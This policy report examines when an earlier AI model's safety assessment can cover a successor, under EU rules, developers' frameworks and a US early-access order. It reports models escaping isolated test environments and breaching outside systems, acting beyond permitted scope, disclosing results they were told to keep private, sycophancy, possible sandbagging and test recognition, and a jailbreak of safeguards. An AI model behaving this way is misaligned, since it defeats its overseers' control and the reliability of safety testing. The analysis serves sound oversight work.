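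Adding tasks to a benchmark does not help if it measures the wrong thing. If the reference model already solves 98% of the tasks, a much more capable successor can score only two points higher. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude benchmarks this close to their maximum score, provided developers replace them quickly enough. A full assessment can also include experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Two models with the same score on written questions might give very different amounts of practical help.

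Campos warns that evaluations could lose much of their value if models can tell when they are being tested. The chapter requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, including on the comparison benchmarks. Outside evaluators might notice underperformance that the developer missed, which is a reason to keep them for new models trained by a different method, even when the benchmark scores match.

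Small increases could also add up. Suppose each model can serve as the reference for the next, and each scores two points higher than the last. The eleventh model would then score 20 points above the first, although only the first had received a complete assessment.

The wording appears to prevent a model that relied on exemptions from acting as a reference for the same risk. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the chapter treats the steps a similarly safe model may skip as parts of that assessment. But Samwald and colleagues do not say so outright. The AI Office could settle the matter by requiring every comparison to be with a fully assessed model. A model could then gain at most two points over that model without losing the exemption, however many releases came between them.

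### The drafters' reasons and their critics

The main argument for the exemption is that effort should go where the risk is. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), written by the Code's chairs, lists proportionality among its principles and calls for stricter measures for higher risks and for uncertain risks of severe harm. This supports an exemption only when the comparison with the earlier model is good. The draft calls that earlier model a "safe originator model".

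The regulator also has limited staff. The chairs and vice-chairs of the *Safety & Security Chapter* say, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they drafted it on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years, and they support expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. If the Office had to study every small variant as closely as the most capable models, it would have less time for those models.

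Some critics of the draft accepted this part of it. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, welcomed the effort to avoid repeating work for derived models but objected to the risks on the list. It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and argued that small developers could not show they had dealt properly with a risk that scientists had not yet clearly defined.

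CSET objects to the limits on publication. Developers have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Papadatos had counted public summaries and external evaluation among the Code's main advances, partly because companies had until then assessed their own work. Developers can skip both for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

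Skipping outside evaluators is easier to justify than skipping the summary. Good evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on a model with new abilities than on a weaker copy of an old one. A summary takes little work once the developer has written its report, and without one outsiders cannot tell which reference model the developer chose or whether the comparison was fair. A short public notice naming the reference model and giving the scores would largely solve this problem.

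### What new developers lose

The exemption favours companies that already have models on the market. Suppose a newcomer's first model is no more capable than a rival's model from early 2025. The rival could skip outside evaluation of its own next small model by comparing it with that older one, but the newcomer could not make the same comparison because it lacks the necessary information about the rival's model. American medical device rules are easier for newcomers in this respect, since a start-up can cite a competitor's device as its predicate.

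The difference is reasonable, because a developer that cannot see a rival's safeguards or training methods has little basis for saying that its own model is as safe. But it still burdens newcomers. appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, disputed the claim that the third draft's safety section was "newcomer friendly", arguing that compliance would still take significant money and institutional capacity. Hugging Face doubted that the rules would keep applying to only 5 to 15 companies, since small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best.

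Other provisions make compliance easier for newcomers. Small and medium-sized companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. Any developer that searches early but cannot find qualified outside evaluators can proceed without them, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A newcomer can also avoid the chapter's security measures if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Theft is less dangerous when a thief could download a better model, so this comparison does not require inside knowledge of the other model.

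A newcomer could also build on an openly available model, but it would need more than the published parameters to use that model as its reference. More small companies could use the exemption if the original developer shared its test results, training details and known weaknesses, but the Code does not oblige the developer to share them for that purpose.

### Has anyone used it?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has used the exemption since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The developer gives its justification to the AI Office in a report that it does not have to publish, and a model that qualifies may have no public summary. METR wrote the exemptions into its template, so a developer that adopts the template would disclose its general policy, but not which models had benefited.

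A missing summary is also ambiguous, because a developer may have had other reasons to consider publication unnecessary. The AI Office could publish how many models relied on the exemption, and how many later lost it, without revealing trade secrets. Outsiders could then start to judge whether similarity to an earlier model was a reliable basis for the exemption.

### Temporary permission for high-risk systems

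The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

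Article 46 of the Act allows a form of provisional certification. A national authority can let a provider sell or operate a particular system in that country before the conformity assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

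The listed grounds for an early start are based on need and do not include the provider's track record. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it needs some evidence before the formal assessment is finished. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within 15 days, the permission stands. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

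In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results, but this cannot undo an arrest or evacuation that has already happened. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, any exemption must come from those laws.

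Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification, whether the provider plans to distribute the changed system further or its current user keeps it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that changes its intended purpose. The size of a software edit therefore does not by itself determine whether the system needs a new assessment.

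When an AI system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes to it do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices.

The requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2027 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. Until those dates, providers have little reason to seek an exemption under Article 46.

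## What AI developers' earlier models reveal about their new ones

The European exemption for similar models resembles a choice AI developers were already making. They often release models only weeks apart, and a full safety assessment takes time, so each developer needs a rule for when an earlier model's assessment still covers a new one. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI.

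### When an earlier assessment stops counting

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to four times the effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms), or if six months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar work had accumulated. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered a full assessment.

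Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small gains could not build up unnoticed over a long series of releases. The company had no way to estimate what fine-tuning added, so it used the six-month limit as a rough substitute. A later version of the policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute as an example of a year's progress. At that pace, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months (12 × ln 4 ÷ ln 9), so the six-month limit would often have applied first.

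Until October 2024, the interval between rounds of tests was three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company doubled it to avoid rushed work after finishing one round three days late. The same review found a more important gap in Anthropic's tests for one field, which it had not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that its first policy called for. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would still be below the danger level after being scaled up considerably. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, but it judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Any rule that applies a test result to a larger model depends on that smooth improvement.

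Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the numerical triggers. Under the new version, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, separately from the system cards that accompany releases. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks from misalignment (goals or behaviour the developer did not intend) or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

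The new wording can catch a dangerous model that a computation threshold would miss, but it lets Anthropic decide what counts as significant. Outsiders could have checked whether six months had passed. Anthropic can also release several models between reports. It launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

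OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also leaves much to judgement. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold of dangerous ability, unless OpenAI's existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. It covers every frontier model intended for release, as well as major changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. The 2023 version promised tests at every doubling of effective compute.

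OpenAI's framework covers updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's output) only if their abilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. This is somewhat circular, because OpenAI may not discover such an increase unless it tests the model. But it has automated tests that it can run often and cheaply, and it can add expert studies when needed. Safeguards also carry over from earlier models, and OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new ones.

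In August 2026 OpenAI used an earlier model as the threshold for deciding which new ones needed more supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Using an earlier model this way is safer than using it to justify an exemption, because OpenAI can treat a new model as at least as capable as Sol until tests show otherwise.

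### Addenda and missing system cards

When a developer considers a new model similar to an old one, it may publish an addendum instead of a full system card. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI did it when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. An addendum works well if the developer reports every test the change could affect. Otherwise the reader has to assume the older results still hold.

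OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That reason concerns capability, and a model can become less safe without becoming more capable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. A late card can still inform the public, but it can't help customers decide whether to use the model at release.

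### Three stages at OpenAI

Developers have since started to assess models earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model without live internet access. Its employees use the model for practical work during internal deployment, and customers receive it during external deployment.

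OpenAI changes its protections as a model's access grows. Early on, it can't be sure the model will behave as intended, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Later, the model's own behaviour and controls on the wider system matter more. The company has also introduced safety cases, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the isolation so staff can find weaknesses first.

Staged reviews produce evidence about the model itself, which is better than evidence about a predecessor. Each step still requires extrapolation, because a model that behaves well in isolation may act differently once it has access to company systems. OpenAI also runs the reviews itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but the company has not described any outside body that can stop a model from advancing.

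OpenAI's research-stage controls have failed at least once since the company tightened them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got around the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

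Anthropic is also moving its checks earlier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model, planned for November 2026, by at least six weeks to raise its safety and security standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He wants the law to require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use one internally.

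### Four successors

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

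OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the fault. The panel that examined the 737 MAX had also criticised assessing changes separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because it covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

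The clearest numerical comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unrequested action outside its permitted scope in 6.3% of simulation runs, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 29.2%.

Even a cautious use of Sol's record would have underestimated Astra's failure rate. Under the worst-case formula for replacement systems from the start of the report, an assessor who was 90% confident that Astra was no worse than Sol should have expected a failure rate of at most about 16%. The institute measured 29.2%, which the formula allows only if the assessor was at most 76% confident.

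Short tests would also have given a misleading picture of Sol. At its rate of 6.3%, Sol had about a 52% chance of getting through ten runs without incident, compared with about 3% for Astra at 29.2%. An assessor who ran each model ten times might well have seen no incidents from Sol, followed by an apparently sudden change in Astra.

The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the figures do not describe the product that customers use. Some of the difference may also reflect ability, since a weaker model could attempt the same thing and fail. Separating ability from the tendency to make the attempt helps a certifier mainly in choosing a remedy, because the danger increased either way.

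Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from Opus 5.5 as "low". Using the earlier rating to predict the later one would have been close but optimistic. Both ratings are the developer's own judgements, and adjacent labels on a scale give little idea of how much the risk changed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, but by the end of the month it had shelved the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gives it as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

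These four pairs cannot show how often a new model turns out worse, because successors that behave much like their predecessors attract less attention. They do show that version numbers are a poor measure of change. The GPT-4o update did not get a new number, and GPT-6.1 Astra's suggests a small revision.

The tendency to leave permitted scope did carry over. Sol and Astra both showed it in the British simulations, and GPT-6.1 Astra showed it in OpenAI's tests. Sol's 6.3% rate would have been a correct warning about later models but a very inaccurate estimate of Astra's rate.

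### Changes in behaviour without new abilities

The Preparedness Framework says that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly. Research on fine-tuning suggests that looking only for increased ability is too narrow a test.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, removed much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A customer could therefore have made the model less safe while only trying to improve it.

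*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, after it was fine-tuned on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did. The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

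For the severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers, the exemption is still defensible, because a model without dangerous abilities can do limited damage however badly it behaves. That argument does not hold for ordinary harms such as sycophancy, or for models derived from Astra, which is already above the High threshold. In those cases, a developer would have to repeat its behavioural tests after fine-tuning even if the model's abilities had not changed.

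### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that they included an unreleased model more capable than Sol and versions of Sol without the usual guardrails. The day before that disclosure, OpenAI said it had withdrawn another internal model because it published test results after being told to keep them private.

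The public had never used any of these versions, so a track record based on released products would have missed all of them. A fair record of an AI developer has to include what happens in its laboratories, and outsiders mostly depend on the developer to report that.

Anthropic's case shows that a developer's knowledge of its own models can be incomplete. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, and disclosed this after OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so for about three months Anthropic's record had looked cleaner than it was. According to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, the company's filing for its share offering refers to four of its models entering other organisations'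 systems. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems.

What these incidents predict depends on their cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that its incidents resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retracted this. If the configuration was at fault, the record reflects more on the developer's engineering, and the risk extends to any model the developer runs in the same environment. If the models' tendencies were at fault, the risk extends to successors trained in a similar way.

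There is evidence of problems with both the engineering and the models themselves. Isolation failed at several companies, which suggests an engineering problem. But a correctly configured model should also stay out of systems it has no permission to enter, even when those systems are left unsecured. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored. If training rewards high scores, later models could develop the same habit.

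The number of known incidents is also disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may vary widely in seriousness.

Developers' promises are another part of their record. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. Anthropic, for example, no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks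 it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments a company won't follow.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached that level, the company was still rewriting the framework. It did pause a significant amount of work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements, which was more reassuring than the state of the framework. A certifier should give more weight to decisions like this, which hold back a developer's own work, than to published commitments that the developer can change.

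### What safety ratings measure

Several organisations grade developers on their records. The best known of these efforts is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. For its July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while Meta received a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems as capable as people.

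A year later, all four of these companies had disclosed breaches. The index was not presented as a way to predict breaches, and its grades were low, but the differences between the grades did not help identify which companies' models would enter other organisations' systems. The index relies largely on what companies publish and on their answers to questions, and a well-written safety policy reveals little about whether a test environment is secure. Even a company that takes security seriously may not know whether its test environments are secure. Mathur reports that Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

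Counting incidents would not necessarily make a rating more accurate. Suppose one developer has four breaches in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has ten and detects 20%. If both publish what they find, the first will report 3.6 on average and the second two. The developer with more breaches will look safer because it monitors its models less closely.

Ratings could correct for differences in monitoring by scoring how much of its own activity a developer monitors and how quickly it discloses what it finds. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, for example, so its future incident count should be more complete than its past one, and may be higher even if its models improve. A regulator that withdrew permission whenever the count rose would give developers a reason to monitor less.

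### Models that recognise a test

Campos's concern about the European rules, that models may be able to tell when they are being tested, applies to all these records too. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well do better.

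A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, so evidence that models can recognise tests does not by itself discredit any developer's record. But it does make clean test results weaker evidence of good behaviour, including when a developer uses old results as evidence about new models.

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour across most situations. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely. The others concern experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Among the limitations, the company lists that tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be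 more common than it believes. thezvi reports that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an assessor begins with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. Two tests each let a misaligned model through 20% of the time, while a sound model always passes. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes both has only about a 1% chance of being misaligned:

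0.2 × 0.2² ÷ (0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8) ≈ 1%.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a misaligned model recognises tests of this kind and passes all of them. The probability that a misaligned model passes both tests then rises from 4% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 33%, and the chance that a model with two passes is misaligned becomes about 8%. Further tests of the same kind can never bring that chance below about 7%. The same limit applies to a developer's record if it used similar tests on its earlier models, because those models could also have passed by recognising the tests.

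Earlier models can affect the evidence about new ones more directly. Anthropic says Claude models now write 90% of its code, according to Exame. The company acknowledges in its scaling policy that models used heavily inside an AI company could influence how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge the new models' safety. A flaw in one model could then make the same flaw in the next one harder to find. This is unlikely in aviation or medicine, where earlier products play no part in testing new ones.

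Developers have some ways to reduce the problem. The Preparedness Framework says that if a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI should either draw out its real abilities or assume a conservative upper limit. OpenAI also tests whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, including stated intentions to cheat, from a model's actions and written reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning helps only while it reflects what the model is doing, so OpenAI has to check this again for each new model.

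## Early access for selected users before general release in the United States

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for the next stage of release. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions. President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. By the end of the month, his administration had caused Anthropic to withdraw two new models, and OpenAI had agreed to offer its newest model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government.

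### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models carry out cyber operations, and to choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

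The same officials had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

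The section's final clause bars reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can ignore the framework. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model rather than at public release. The order does not specify how long the partner stage should last or what evidence should end it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Another gap is that the benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

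### Choosing the users

Early access is provisional because partners use the model before tests of its safeguards are finished. Confidence in these users makes up for some of the missing evidence about the model. Limiting the number of users reduces expected harm and benefit in the same proportion, but choosing trusted users can reduce harm more than benefit.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious gap. Release does more good than harm if the harm from a gap is less than three times the benefit of a sound model. Among the general public, some of whom would exploit the gap, the harm might be ten times the benefit. Among security teams at banks and utilities, it might be no larger than the benefit. The developer could justify releasing the model to the security teams but not to everyone. General release would become worthwhile once further tests had brought the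 chance of a gap below about 9%.

Early-access partners can show whether a system's safeguards obstruct legitimate work. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this as one purpose of OpenAI's preview. The partners can show little about deliberate misuse, because the developer and the government picked them for being unlikely to attempt it. Evidence about misuse has to come mainly from red teaming, which OpenAI continued during the preview.

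Early access also lets defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tools. This can justify a preview even if the developer learns nothing from it. A preview meant to test safeguards should end when the tests are good enough, while one meant to help defenders should end when they have had time to make repairs. The order has both aims but no rule for choosing between the two end dates.

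### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the action as a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and apparently a significant new use of that law. The clause against licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only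 what officials can do under Section 3 of the order.

Accounts differ on why the government acted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* mentions concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government acted after Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. All three accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, a better filter on Fable would not prevent unauthorised access to Mythos.

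Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests. If they are right, the report was evidence that Fable's filter could be bypassed, but not that bypassing it gave attackers anything new. Officials could still reasonably have asked what else would get through the filter, but they could have done so while leaving the model on sale.

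On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about unreported jailbreaks. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards.

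### Holding back GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners first. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

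OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that it had 20 initial partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it shared names with the government, which gave feedback. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, the company announced that general release would be on 9 July.

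Accounts differ on whether the government gave permission. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had received a green light. A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official's reply is accurate about Section 3 of the order. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after Commerce had used another law to stop a rival's models, so it had reason to treat the request as more than advice. Lutnick had also said publicly that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

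| Model | Limits began | First wider access | General release | Days from limits to general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June, three days after release | None before general release | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June, three days after release to partners | 26 June, more than 100 US institutions | Not intended | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, at first release | Partner list due to grow the following week | 9 July | 13 |

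Neither restriction covered what models do inside the companies that make them. For example, limiting GPT-5.6's first customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved were running in OpenAI's own tests.

### An unpublished framework

The officials met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmark and threshold are classified. The White House did not publish the framework, although it is unclassified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

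In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. A large developer that knows the procedure can plan its tests and launch dates around it, while a newcomer has to guess what the procedure involves.

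Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. If developers knew the tests, they could train a model to score below the threshold without making it safer, and the tests might reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. Neither reason applies to procedural details, such as whom a developer should contact, how the government protects the developer's secrets, or how the developer can challenge a decision. Publishing these details would have few drawbacks and would remove much of the advantage.

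Open models would still fit the framework poorly. A developer can offer an open model to a few partners first, but cannot withdraw it once anyone can download its parameters. The preview therefore has to produce better evidence than one run by a company that can shut off access, as Anthropic did within hours.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the framework is being used. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first in September, but a staged launch does not by itself show that the government asked for it or tested the model. Developers also limit early access on their own judgement, as Anthropic did with an earlier version of Mythos, and without published results outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September, which includes outside auditors, is also voluntary.

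### Who counts as a trusted partner

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, objects that the trusted-partner label has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation deserves it. Some of the qualifications were commercial. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, access was limited to partners and organisations that had an OpenAI account representative. This makes it easy to find known customers quickly, but a rural hospital or small utility is less likely than a large software company to have a representative.

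Partners can also have interests in the outcome. Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the ban on Fable. It also distributes both companies' models through its cloud business and is helping Anthropic write a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. These interests don't show that the report was wrong or made in bad faith, but they strengthen the case for stating in advance what partners may do with early access and how officials should check their reports.

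The Federation also criticises letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models exceed it, since no outside expert would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors because they do not depend on money from the developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for partners based on the work they do, and the security agencies would keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, although the centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

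### Should review be compulsory?

In May, before Trump signed the order, Castro argued against compulsory review in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank. He compared AI models to software and publications, which Americans can generally release without permission. He warned that aircraft reviews take five to nine years while AI models take months to develop, that foreign developers would continue regardless, and that officials could delay a company's products for political reasons. He preferred voluntary tests and better funding for CAISI.

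The June cases give mixed support to these arguments. The delays of 13 and 19 days were much shorter than an aircraft review, but the cases involved only two companies and had a Cabinet secretary's attention. A routine process for many models could be slower. The Kimi result supports Castro's point about foreign models, at least for simple tasks. His political warning looks stronger than it did in May, but the government blocked Anthropic's models without any pre-approval law, so avoiding a formal system did not keep officials out of release decisions.

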